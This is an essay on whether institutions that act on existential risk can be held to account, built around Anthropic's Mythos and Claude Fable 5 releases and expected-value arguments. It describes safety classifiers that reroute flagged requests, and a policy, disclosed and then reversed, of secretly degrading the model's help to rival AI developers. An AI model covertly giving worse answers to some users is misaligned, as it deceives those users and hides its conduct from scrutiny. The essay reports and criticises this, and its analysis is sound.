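# Can institutions that act on existential risk be held to account?

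## What accountability requires and what existential risk changes

On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it declined to release to the public. Anthropic wrote that the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company described only a small fraction of them, because over 99% were still unpatched and it considered publishing the details irresponsible. About 50 organisations got access, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. Nearly everyone else had to take most of the claim on trust. The nearest precedent, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, was in 2019, when OpenAI temporarily withheld its GPT-2 model.

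The episode is a mild example of a wider problem. Some companies, government agencies and campaigns justify their actions by the danger that humanity could die out or permanently lose control of its future. Rivals, regulators, courts and voters check most institutions and catch some of their mistakes. Critics, including the technology writers Ben Thompson and John Gruber, argue that these checks weaken when an institution claims to be averting the end of the world. Defenders reply that outsiders can verify such claims and that law can limit the powers institutions use them to justify. Judging between these positions requires fairly exact definitions of existential risk and accountability, because people use both terms loosely.

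### Which risks are existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached the definition by sorting risks according to how many people a disaster would strike and whether they could recover. Existential risks are global and allow no recovery. Bostrom called other global disasters endurable, including major recessions and a world war fought with conventional weapons, which would be horrible but would leave humanity able to rebuild.

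Extinction is only one form of existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) also included permanent stagnation, a technologically mature civilisation that is irreparably flawed, and a mature civilisation that starts well but is later ruined. Humanity can therefore survive an existential catastrophe, for instance under a stable world regime that permanently blocks further technological change. Not every extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, either. Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity's end is physically inevitable, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes early.

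Bostrom used an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show why existential risk deserves separate treatment. Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought most people see a bigger difference between the first two than between the last two. Parfit believed the difference between the last two was far bigger, because extinction would also prevent all of later human history. Anyone who agrees will give even a small chance of extinction enormous weight, which is the starting point of expected-value arguments for extraordinary measures.

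Commercial risk, however large, differs from existential risk because it leaves people who can learn from a failure. When a carmaker goes bankrupt over a brake defect, its creditors lose money, its rivals pick up its customers, and the next carmaker tests its brakes more carefully.

By Bostrom's standard, the warning about Mythos was not existential either. Anthropic wrote that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe", which is a grave but endurable catastrophe. Some of the company's staff go much further. In September 2026, according to TheWrap, Anthropic's science lead Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that he thought the risk from present models was low, and that he worried about a future superintelligence that arises when AI systems build their own successors. The two warnings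 come from the same company but differ in how they can be tested. Testers can find out whether a model breaks into computers, but nobody can run a trial of the extinction Hubinger describes.

### What counts as being held to account

"Accountability" has come to mean almost any virtue an institution might have. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union, Mark Bovens compared the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition. He defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office.

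Bovens made two points about consequences that later disputes tend to blur. First, consequences need only be possible, so a forum that never punishes anyone can still hold an actor to account as long as the actor knows that it might. Second, a body other than the forum can impose them. For example, an ombudsman usually cannot force an agency to do anything, but can expose waste to a parliament that can.

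A car whose brakes fail through a design fault shows how much falls outside the definition.

| Response to the fault | Forum | Must the maker explain? | Questions and judgement | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An owner complains to the maker | The owner, weakly | No; a form letter will do | The owner can ask, and can think what she likes of the answer | None that the owner can impose |
| A safety regulator orders a recall | The regulator | Yes, with records and test data | Yes | Repairs at the maker's cost, perhaps a fine |
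| An injured driver sues | The court | Yes, with evidence | Yes, in detail | Damages |
| A buyer chooses another brand | None | No | The buyer judges without asking | A lost sale |

Lost sales may hurt the maker more than any lawsuit, but they are not accountability, because no one asked the maker anything and it may never learn why the buyers left. The complaint also falls short, because the maker learns exactly what is wrong but has little reason to care. Publishing the crash data would not make the maker accountable either. Bovens argues that transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, since no particular forum has to read what the actor discloses.

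Anthropic's conduct over Mythos meets about half of the definition. The company published a 245-page technical document with the announcement and gave early access to the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. The Institute ran its own trials and reported that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. It also reported that the test systems had almost no defences, which Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, likened in Scientific American to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. So Anthropic gave an account, and the Institute did some questioning and reached a verdict. But Anthropic was under no obligation, because it chose whom to let in, and it faced no formal consequences, because the Institute is not a regulator. Bovens does allow for obligations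 that an actor imposes on itself, such as voluntary audits, but an actor that can withdraw its consent is accountable only while it chooses to be.

Bovens's scheme also needs some adapting to apply to companies, because he wrote about public bodies. Those bodies hold power that voters have delegated through parliaments and ministers, and they must answer back up the same chain. A private AI developer is outside that chain and answers only to the forums that the law, its owners or its own promises create.

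### Exit and voice

The lost sale and the complaint correspond to two mechanisms that the economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) for correcting a declining organisation. Its customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. Voice includes complaining, voting and organising. Competition works through exit, while oversight is a formal, funded kind of voice. Boards, regulators, courts and legislatures all raise objections that an organisation cannot simply ignore.

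Exit takes little effort and managers notice it quickly, but they learn from it only that something is wrong, while voice can identify the problem. The two can also undermine each other. Hirschman noticed that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so an organisation under mild competition may lose its best critics and carry on as before. Sometimes the possibility of exit or voice is enough to influence an organisation. Inspectors in Britain and the Netherlands put their reports on individual schools online, and Bovens found little evidence that many parents responded with exit or voice, but head teachers still felt a growing obligation to account for themselves in public.

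Existential risk makes exit less effective for customers. A driver who distrusts one maker's brakes can escape most of the danger by buying another car, but a customer who leaves one AI developer for another still faces the risk from the first developer's models. Bostrom argues that lower existential risk is a global public good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they paid for it, so markets may supply too little of it. Staff can combine exit with voice, because a resignation can also carry a message. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he announced it in a post, which TheWrap quoted, saying that AI's own builders "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Lawmakers repeated his message within days.

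### What correction needs

An institution's error gets corrected when someone who can make the institution change course discovers it. The error has to be visible, someone has to be able to act on it, and there has to be time to act. Faulty car brakes easily meet all three conditions. They fail on the road where people can see it, a regulator has power over the carmaker, and most of the cars with the same defect have not crashed yet.

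Existential risks leave "no opportunity to learn from errors," Bostrom wrote in 2002, and he concluded that societies must act in advance and bear the moral and economic burden of doing so. Accountability in Bovens's sense happens after the fact, when actors account to a forum for what they have done. He grants that many actors foresee the verdict and adjust their policies beforehand, so accountability also affects future conduct. But that effect depends on actors expecting the forum to still exist when a verdict is due. If a company caused human extinction, for example, no regulator would be left to fine it.

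Existential risk also makes an institution's mistakes harder to see. Decisive proof that it underrated the danger comes with the catastrophe. There may never be proof that it overrated the danger, because successful precaution would also result in nothing happening. Hubinger's estimate of somewhat more than 10% over a decade, for example, implies that humanity will most likely be fine, so ten quiet years would do little to discredit it. Overrating the danger can itself do permanent harm. A world regime that permanently froze technology to prevent extinction would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's own classification.

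Whether there is a party able to act depends more on law and politics than on the risk. Before a disaster, courts, legislatures and boards have whatever powers people have given them. Afterward, there may be no survivors, or the survivors may no longer be able to change anything.

All this applies to the final catastrophe, but much of what an institution does in the name of preventing it is ordinary conduct, and outsiders can discover failures in that conduct before it is too late. They can check the tests the institution ran, the promises it kept or broke, and the incidents it reported. In the case of Mythos, the reason for keeping a flaw's details secret ends once the flaw is patched, and outsiders can then compare the flaw with what Anthropic said about it.

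In the April announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted, Anthropic said that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available but hoped to deploy models of that class widely once it had better safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that nine weeks later the company released one, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. The safeguards may have improved that fast, or the company may have overstated the danger in April. The announcements are consistent with either explanation, and an outsider would have to test the safeguards to decide between them.

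### Three questions that the dispute mixes

People who argue about a company that warns of catastrophe may be disputing whether the danger is real, whether the company believes its own warning, or whether anyone could correct the company if it were wrong. They often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) is sceptical about the danger. It argued that AI firms were "not very close" to a system that could threaten humanity, that progress had slowed, and that policymakers should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms. The Institute's results with Mythos nine months later suggest that the commentary's evidence about capabilities soon became outdated. Yet the commentary also conceded that nobody had solved the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, and that building generally intelligent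 systems before solving it seemed "extremely risky". Hubinger says much the same about superintelligence, so the two disagree largely about how soon the danger could arrive.

An institution can be right to raise an alarm that turns out to be false. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk of its time, because people have to act on the best estimate they have.

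Most of the suspicion around Mythos was about sincerity. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, noted that security officers and vendors have a rational incentive to stress the worst case, and Martin observed that organisations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity". The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, wanted to discount AI companies' claims almost entirely until outsiders can verify them. Coxon's resignation suggests that the concern is sincere, at least among Anthropic's staff. He said that they understood the stakes and built the technology anyway because they trusted no one else to do it responsibly, whereas many at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the stakes. We cannot infer the size of the danger from any of this. People who sincerely expect the end of the world can be mistaken, and Swire and Martin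 both accept that Mythos was a significant advance, whatever Anthropic stood to gain from the news.

That leaves correction, which would be needed whatever the answers to the other two. If the danger is real, a sincere developer can still choose the wrong safeguard, and the mistake will do more harm than most. If the danger is small, somebody has to be able to show that it is and wind down the measures taken against it. Dilip Sarangan, an analyst at the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, complained to TheWrap that self-governance remains the dominant model for AI, although no one governs aviation, medicine or energy that way. Aviation authorities inspect airlines even though the airlines' own managers want to prevent crashes.

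## The argument that existential-risk claims put institutions beyond correction

Ben Thompson thinks Anthropic's leaders believe that nobody else worries enough about superintelligence, so they see leaving control to anybody else as part of the danger. If he is right, they come close to believing that outside oversight makes a disaster more likely, which airline managers don't believe about safety inspections, even if they resent the inspectors.

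Thompson made the case in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* in June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. He started with ordinary business motives. AI developers have lost tens of billions of dollars on models that competitors soon copy, so they want to deal directly with users instead of supplying a commodity to software companies. They also want records of how people use their models to help train better ones, and they would rather not help their rivals. Thompson finds these motives understandable, but he worries that Anthropic explains each step as safety and means it. He wrote that the justifications work because "to Anthropic, they aren't justifications".

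Thompson compared the company to Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as good for its users, and was often right. He can accept that from a company whose phones he is free not to buy. He is much less comfortable when people who are sure they know best are building something that might rival the power of states.

Gruber responded on 15 June with his own comparison. He argued that Apple makes a $20,000 gold watch when it gets carried away by design, while Microsoft or Google faces antitrust remedies when it gets carried away by market share, and the world survives whatever damage the monopolist does first. Anthropic reminded him of a religion whose members take its core beliefs on faith and trust only their own priesthood to control a godlike intelligence. Gruber doubts that large language models lead to superintelligence, though he conceded that nobody can claim to know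 this. His objection applies even if the danger is not real, because a company that was certain about superintelligence but wrong would be just as hard to persuade.

### The argument step by step

Neither writer sets out premises, but in Hirschman's terms the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Institutions make mistakes, and they mostly correct them under pressure from exit and voice.
2. That pressure works only if the institution cares about losing customers or answering objections.
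3. People who believe that humanity's survival depends on their institution have reason to discount both. Lost sales are a small price for survival, and critics seem not to have understood the stakes.
4. Nobody can refute the belief in time, because decisive evidence would arrive only with the catastrophe.
5. So the institution's mistakes persist, including its mistakes about how to prevent the catastrophe.

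This argument applies to other institutions as well as companies. A security agency that thought only it could prevent its country's annihilation would have the same reason to ignore a parliamentary committee.

The argument relies most on premise 3, and high stakes alone are not enough to support it. A chemist who thinks her flask might explode has more reason than usual to ask a colleague to check the apparatus, unless she thinks her colleagues are incompetent. Similarly, a developer that fears extinction has a reason to want more scrutiny, unless it believes its own judgement is better than that of anyone who might overrule it. The argument therefore depends on whether Anthropic believes this.

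Thompson argues from two episodes. First, Anthropic clashed with the US Department of War, which wanted to use Claude for anything legal, while Anthropic wanted tighter controls on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Then, at Fable's launch, Anthropic announced that it would secretly make the model less helpful to people building rival models. Thompson concluded that the company thinks no one else should build frontier models, that it should therefore have the final say over AI, and that its leaders effectively want power over everyone. The first conclusion is plausible, but two episodes are thin evidence for the other two.

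Other evidence is mixed. Coxon's account of colleagues who trusted no one else with the technology closely matches the belief Thompson describes. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". *AI Waves 13* (2026), a newsletter from the investment firm Nazaré Ventures, reports that he proposed a regulator modelled on the American aviation authority, with mandatory testing and the power to block releases. A company determined to have the final say would have little obvious reason to ask for such a regulator, unless it expected the rules to hurt its competitors more.

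Even if all four premises are granted, the conclusion does not quite follow, because an institution can have a reason to discount objections without being able to ignore them. A court order binds a company even if the company has no respect for the judge's reasoning. In June 2026, within days of Fable's launch, Anthropic complied with a government order to take the model offline, despite its objections. The argument needs a further premise, that the institution can also defy or win over the people with power to compel it. Thompson's fear of a company stronger than a state would supply that premise, but it concerns a possible future company.

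Premise 4 also gives institutions less protection from correction than it seems to, because individual decisions rest on smaller claims, such as that a filter blocks cyberattacks, and those can be shown false in an afternoon.

### Cynical, sincere and structural versions

Critics who think existential-risk claims put institutions beyond correction disagree about what drives those institutions. Some think the warnings are marketing or a bid for favourable rules. Thompson and Gruber think the institutions are sincere and that their conviction is the problem. Others think motive hardly matters, because anyone in the same position would act the same way.

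Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making, gave a cynical account of the AI industry's warnings in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. In December 1953, American tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to call for more research into the harms of smoking. AI executives, by contrast, talk up future harms, he argued, which makes documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it. He pointed out that executives including Elon Musk called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and that none of them observed it. By that September, the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the industry's extinction warning and praising its voluntary rules, and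 a few months later she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

Others have pointed to financial motives. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* noted that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026, and called the essay a pitch deck. CMSWire's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* reported that the computer scientist Andrew Ng had earlier accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI.

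Timing of this kind is weak evidence. A founder who sincerely feared AI and wanted to build it more safely than others would also write essays and raise money, often in the same month. Kayser-Bril's own historical account is mixed evidence too. He observes that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe, which is odd if frightening the public is good for business. It would be much better evidence if executives had admitted in private documents that they did not believe their warnings, but neither he nor The New Republic offers any such documents. Another sign would be warnings that fade once they start to cost the company money. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in 2024 published an essay on the coming age of AI that did not mention extinction. This is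 consistent with the cynical explanation, but also with his having changed his mind.

The evidence that matters for the sincere version of the argument is how believers act when nobody inside the institution has a reason to object. Thompson contrasts Anthropic with OpenAI, a research laboratory that became a consumer company by accident and, he thinks, lost its lead because of internal conflict. Many of OpenAI's best people left, a good number of them for Anthropic, whose staff now find that their mission and their business support the same policies. In a later Stratechery summary, he wrote that everything Anthropic does looks self-serving from outside, even as the company grows surer of its own purity. If he is right, Anthropic has lost a source of correction, because it no longer has the usual conflict between staff who sell the products and staff who worry about the risks. Coxon's departure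 shows that some internal dissent survives.

A single New Republic article moved from the cynical version to the structural one, arguing that if the leaders of an AI company wanted to stop, their employees would defect to competitors, their valuation would collapse, their investors would sue, and China would carry on. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper for AlgorithmWatch, add that worrying about extinction costs a company nothing in the near term, because its profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. They also object to expected-value arguments, because in them even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any present harm, however honest the person doing the calculation. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, made a political version of the point, telling CMSWire that people who fear AI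 might be unintentionally helping big firms.

If the structural version is right, investors should punish a developer that holds back. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general sale in April 2026, and by June, according to Nazaré Ventures, investors valued the company at $965 billion. This counts against the idea that investors punish every delay, but it is a small counterexample, since withholding one model for nine weeks while selling others is far less than stopping.

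### A test case: the restrictions on Claude Fable 5

The three versions explain the same conduct differently, and Fable 5 provides an unusually well-documented example. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for vetted users. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for certain kinds of request. When a classifier detects one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic estimated that this would happen in under 5% of sessions.

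Two of the classifiers cover dangerous uses, namely hacking and biology or chemistry. Another covers distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable's answers to copy its abilities cheaply. Anthropic also restricted help with building frontier models, such as designing the systems that train them. At first, users could not see when this happened. According to Anthropic's original wording, which Willison (2026) copied out before the company replaced it, Anthropic would alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal computations or lightly retrain it, so that Fable gave worse help. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

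| Restriction | Anthropic's reason | Commercial effect | What the user saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | The model makes cyberattacks easier and cheaper | Annoys paying customers | A notice |
| Biology and chemistry | The model might help to design dangerous viruses | Drives away some researchers | A notice |
| Distillation | Copies could spread without safeguards | Stops rivals from copying cheaply | A notice |
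| Building frontier models, first version | Other developers could speed up without adequate safeguards | Gives rivals worse help | Nothing |
| Building frontier models, revised version | The same | The same | A notice |

The blogger Manton Reece quoted a passage in which Thompson saw Anthropic's decision to block distillation as a hard-nosed move to cut off competitors, and expected the company's supporters to see it as a regrettable safety measure. Anthropic would have blocked distillation under either reading, so the block itself is not evidence of its motive. That evidence has to come from details that a cautious company and a merely competitive one would handle differently.

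One such detail is how much a restriction costs the company that imposes it. The hacking filter is expensive for Anthropic. Nazaré Ventures reported that a security researcher at IBM found Fable refused almost anything related to hacking, even reading a blog post, and Anthropic admitted that it had tuned the filters too strictly. A company that cared only about sales would have loosened them before launch. Blocking distillation, by contrast, protects Anthropic from what Thompson regards as the main threat to its business.

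The restrictions also rest on different evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, devotes long sections to tests of hacking and biological ability. In one exercise, two of three teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 outperformed all three teams that included specialists. On the danger of speeding up other AI developers, Anthropic wrote that it remained "uncertain about the severity of these risks". It also noted that its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, so a commercial rule was in place before this safeguard.

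Anthropic's launch announcement promised exceptions for vetted security organisations and biologists, who would get access to the abilities withheld in Fable, but it offered none for AI developers. If the worry is about developers without adequate safeguards, a rival that could demonstrate good ones should qualify. Anthropic might reply that it cannot inspect a rival's safeguards, or that helping even a careful developer speeds up the race. But the second reply also applies to Anthropic, whose staff use Mythos 5 for their own research, according to the same system card. The policy makes sense as a safety measure only if one assumes that Anthropic's progress is safer than other developers', and premise 3 depends on the same assumption.

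Anthropic did not always give the same reason for restricting AI research. According to Nazaré Ventures, it told Wired that the restriction was meant to keep foreign adversaries from using its best model to catch up with the United States. A filter with that purpose would not need to cover a university laboratory in California.

On this evidence, the hacking and biology filters are what Anthropic says they are. The restriction on building frontier models looks at least partly commercial. The distillation filter is harder to classify. Nazaré Ventures goes too far in claiming that it protects the business and not the public, because a copy of Fable without the hacking filter would be as dangerous as the original without it. Nazaré also has its own interest in the matter, since its portfolio includes Prime Intellect, a developer of open AI whose research lead accused the big laboratories of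 pulling the ladder up behind them.

A company can sometimes separate its safety reasons from its commercial ones by giving up the commercial benefit. With Fable, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, which it said would help it catch attackers who spread their work over many requests. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time a person viewed it. Thompson pointed out that nothing stops the company from changing its mind later, and that it could have stored the data with a third party. That would have kept most of the safety benefit and made the promise easier to believe.

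The secret restriction also tested the argument's conclusion that believers' mistakes persist. Researchers were furious, and the research platform alphaXiv complained that someone who gets a silently weakened answer cannot tell whether the idea, the code or the provider is at fault. In response to the protests, Anthropic apologised within two days, told Wired that it had "made the wrong trade-off", and made the restriction visible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the secrecy a serious mistake but thought that Anthropic had legitimate reasons, even if some were competitive, to keep others from building frontier models with Fable.

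However, voice worked because Anthropic had described the policy in its own system card. Without that disclosure, an affected researcher would have had only a bad answer as evidence. The company also kept the restriction, though it changed how it enforced it.

### Whether guardians escape liability

A related criticism concerns harms that have already happened. In Business Insider's *Focusing on future AI doom lets companies dodge responsibility today*, Tobias Osborne, a physicist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that AI firms present themselves as guardians against the collapse of civilisation, and that governments then treat them "like national-security actors rather than product vendors, which dilutes liability". He said the companies get secrecy, subsidies and lenient regulators, while the public suffers psychological harm from chatbots and the taking of copyrighted work. Müller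 and Spielkamp similarly argue that safety research lets companies look responsible while avoiding accountability for more immediate harms.

So far, Osborne's claim about liability does not fit well with what courts have done. Research summarised by Oxford Law Blogs (2026) found that courts have treated harms from AI as the responsibility of the corporations that develop and deploy it, using familiar doctrines such as negligence and product liability. A German court held Google responsible after its AI-written search summaries described two real businesses as scams. The EU has begun to enforce its AI Act, and a separate directive in December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for defective AI software, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). These examples show that ordinary law still applies to AI companies, but they don't show what a court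 would do if a developer pleaded that it had acted to prevent a catastrophe.

Osborne's argument about secrecy is stronger. According to Nazaré Ventures, in June the US government told its own AI evaluator to stop publishing and moved testing into a secret system run by the security agencies. Governments handle weapons this way, and the secrecy leaves an injured customer with less evidence to bring to court.

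Concern about extinction can also be a reason to increase liability. Nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe too large to insure, so Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* proposes that courts make AI developers pay more than ordinary compensation after a near miss, an incident that does little harm but shows how a much larger harm could occur. The extra payment would be for creating the risk of that larger harm. The proposal would be much harder to defend if nobody took that risk seriously.

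### Replies to the argument

Defenders of those who warn of existential risk can point out that warnings invite restriction. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* remarked that AI executives now seem baffled when the public takes them at their word. The order against Fable suggests that governments may also take them at their word. Thompson asked why Anthropic would fight a government that was doing what the company claimed to want.

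Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* predicted the opposite effect, that fear of an all-powerful machine would make countries race to build it first, which would attract investment and weaken the case for regulation. Both effects can occur at once, since a government can subsidise an industry and also seize control of its products. But a company that wanted only investment could promise a powerful machine without warning that it might kill everyone.

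Many of the people who warn also have no AI products to sell. Hundreds of researchers signed the 2023 statement alongside the executives. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who stayed in academia, is now among the most prominent people warning of extinction, and Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002, before DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* is right that the loudest prophets of superintelligence include the people building it, but they did not invent the worry. The worry's origins outside the industry do not show whether Anthropic would listen if Bengio told it to stop.

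Finally, a mixed motive does not make a claim false. A drug company profits if people believe that its vaccine works, and the vaccine may still work. The cynical version of the argument therefore does not show that the danger is unreal, since even a dishonest company can be right about it. The sincere version still stands, because it does not depend on the company being wrong about the danger. Thompson accepts that Mythos may well be as capable as Anthropic says and that a cautious release was justified, and Gruber allows that the believers could be right about superintelligence. Their complaint is about who can overrule the company when it is wrong. A regulator can overrule a vaccine maker, which has to submit its trial data before it can sell the vaccine.

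## Whether a warning of extinction can be weighed and tested

Before a vaccine goes on sale, researchers run trials to count how many people it protects and how many it harms, and its later use in millions of patients shows whether the trials were right. Nobody can do either for a measure against extinction. Its supporters have to multiply the probability of extinction by the size of the loss, with no past human extinction on which to base either figure.

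Insurers and engineers routinely compare risks by multiplying the probability of a loss by its size, so a 1% chance of losing 1,000 lives amounts to an expected loss of ten lives. Bostrom applied this method to human survival in a 2013 paper and argued that, on many theories of value, even fairly small reductions in existential risk are worth an enormous amount. He derived a rule of thumb called maxipok, which says that anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

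### What one chance in a million is worth

Suppose a government can spend $100 billion on a measure that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the measure saves 8,000 expected lives at $12.5 million each. American transport officials value a life at about that much when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, so the measure would be expensive but defensible.

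The cost per expected life saved falls if the calculation also includes the future generations that Parfit had in mind. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) collects several estimates of how many people that could be, as part of a critique of this way of reasoning. The low estimate, from Jason Matheny, is 10^16 (ten million billion) and assumes that humanity stays on Earth. With that estimate, the same $100 billion saves ten billion expected lives at $10 each.

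| Who counts | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 8,000 | $12.5 million |
| People alive today, plus future people discounted at 1% a year | About 21 billion | About 21,000 | About $4.8 million |
| All future people, on Matheny's estimate | 10^16 | 10 billion | $10 |

The middle row assumes 130 million births a year forever and treats each life as worth 1% less for every year it lies in the future.

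At $10 a life, a government could justify spending almost any amount on the measure. If it values a life at $12.5 million, it could spend up to $125 quadrillion, which is roughly a thousand years of the world's economic output. Alternatively, at a budget of $100 billion, the measure would still be worth buying if it cut the risk by only one in a trillion. No instrument or study could detect a change that small, so no critic could show that the measure had failed to deliver it. By the same arithmetic, a measure that killed a billion people would be justified if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in ten million.

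Bostrom's numbers are far bigger. Cremer and Kemp quote a calculation that starts from a 1% chance of 10^54 future people. On that basis, he wrote, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. The figures as quoted give a result about a trillion times larger than the one he stated. The error doesn't change the conclusion, which suggests that the exact inputs matter little once the future is this large.

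In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead traced the priority of preventing extinction to four ethical positions. He holds that it is important that people exist in the future, that further flourishing is worth no less once humanity has already had a lot of it, that we should not discount future benefits, and that we should maximise expected value even in a one-off gamble with a low probability and high stakes. Rejecting just one of these can be enough to bring the price back up. Someone who thinks that nobody loses by never existing gets the price in the top row of the table, and someone who discounts the future by even 1% a year gets a price close to it.

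### Tiny chances, rights and tyranny

The best-known attack on this kind of arithmetic also comes from Bostrom. In his short dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life in return. Pascal thinks the chance that the man can deliver is one in ten quadrillion. That still comes to 100 expected happy days, and the wallet is worth only one happy day, so Pascal hands it over. If Pascal had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised more.

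*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the mugging to a pub and removes the magic. The mugger asks for a pint of beer, relying on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it. Philosophers call the willingness to accept such deals fanaticism. Cremer and Kemp know of no practical and consistent way to avoid it, although they acknowledge good arguments for accepting it.

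People who warn about AI usually reply that their probabilities are not tiny. This is fair when applied to the danger itself, since Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is far higher than the mugger's one in ten quadrillion. But the expected value of a measure depends on how much it lowers the risk, and that reduction can be minute even if the risk is large. Anthropic's secret restriction on Fable 5, for example, might have made extinction less likely by one in a thousand, by one in a trillion or not at all. The size of the danger alone therefore doesn't justify such a step.

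Another reply is that some acts are wrong however much good they would do. A surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with his organs. Someone with this view can accept every figure in the table and still refuse to let a government imprison people without trial to prevent extinction. Maxipok is consistent with this view, since it covers only the impartial good and is only a rule of thumb. But rights are a weaker limit than they look, because many people who believe in them make exceptions when enough lives are at stake, and no stakes are higher than extinction. A right with that exception protects people only if someone other than the institution claiming the emergency decides whether there is one.

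A permanent tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe, so the same arithmetic can count against a measure. Suppose the $100 billion pays for worldwide surveillance that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million but raises the chance of permanent tyranny by two in a million. If tyranny would destroy all the value of those 10^16 future lives, the measure does as much net expected harm as it was supposed to do good. If tyranny would destroy half their value, the expected harm and benefit cancel out. Nobody can measure either probability, so the government cannot use this calculation to decide whether to build the system or ban it.

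Cremer and Kemp describe Bostrom's 2019 proposal for dealing with inventions that would destroy civilisation by default. It could involve compulsory "freedom tags" with cameras and microphones, and officials who watch the recordings and can send in the police. Bostrom presented this as what safety might require if such inventions exist. Cremer and Kemp worry that autocrats would find the recommendation useful whether or not such inventions exist, and that it could help create the dystopia it was meant to prevent.

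Even people who care mostly about the distant future need not put extinction first. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects maxipok, the principle of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, arguing that many other ways of improving the long-run future rival reducing existential risk in expected value.

### Who chooses the weights

Cremer and Kemp object that a small and unusual group has decided for everyone whether future people count. They call the dominant view in the study of existential risk the techno-utopian approach and divide it into three beliefs. Total utilitarians hold that more happy lives are always better. Transhumanists want humanity to develop into something longer-lived and more capable. Strong longtermists think that effects on the far future should usually decide what we do now. Few people hold even one of these beliefs. Cremer and Kemp cite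 a survey of philosophers in which under a quarter identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. The field is concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money comes from billionaires.

How people value different futures affects which outcomes they count as disasters. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers both extinction in a nuclear war and a future in which humanity lives sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would find this bizarre. They want researchers to study the risk of extinction separately from the question of which futures are good, and they want assemblies of ordinary citizens to judge the policies researchers recommend.

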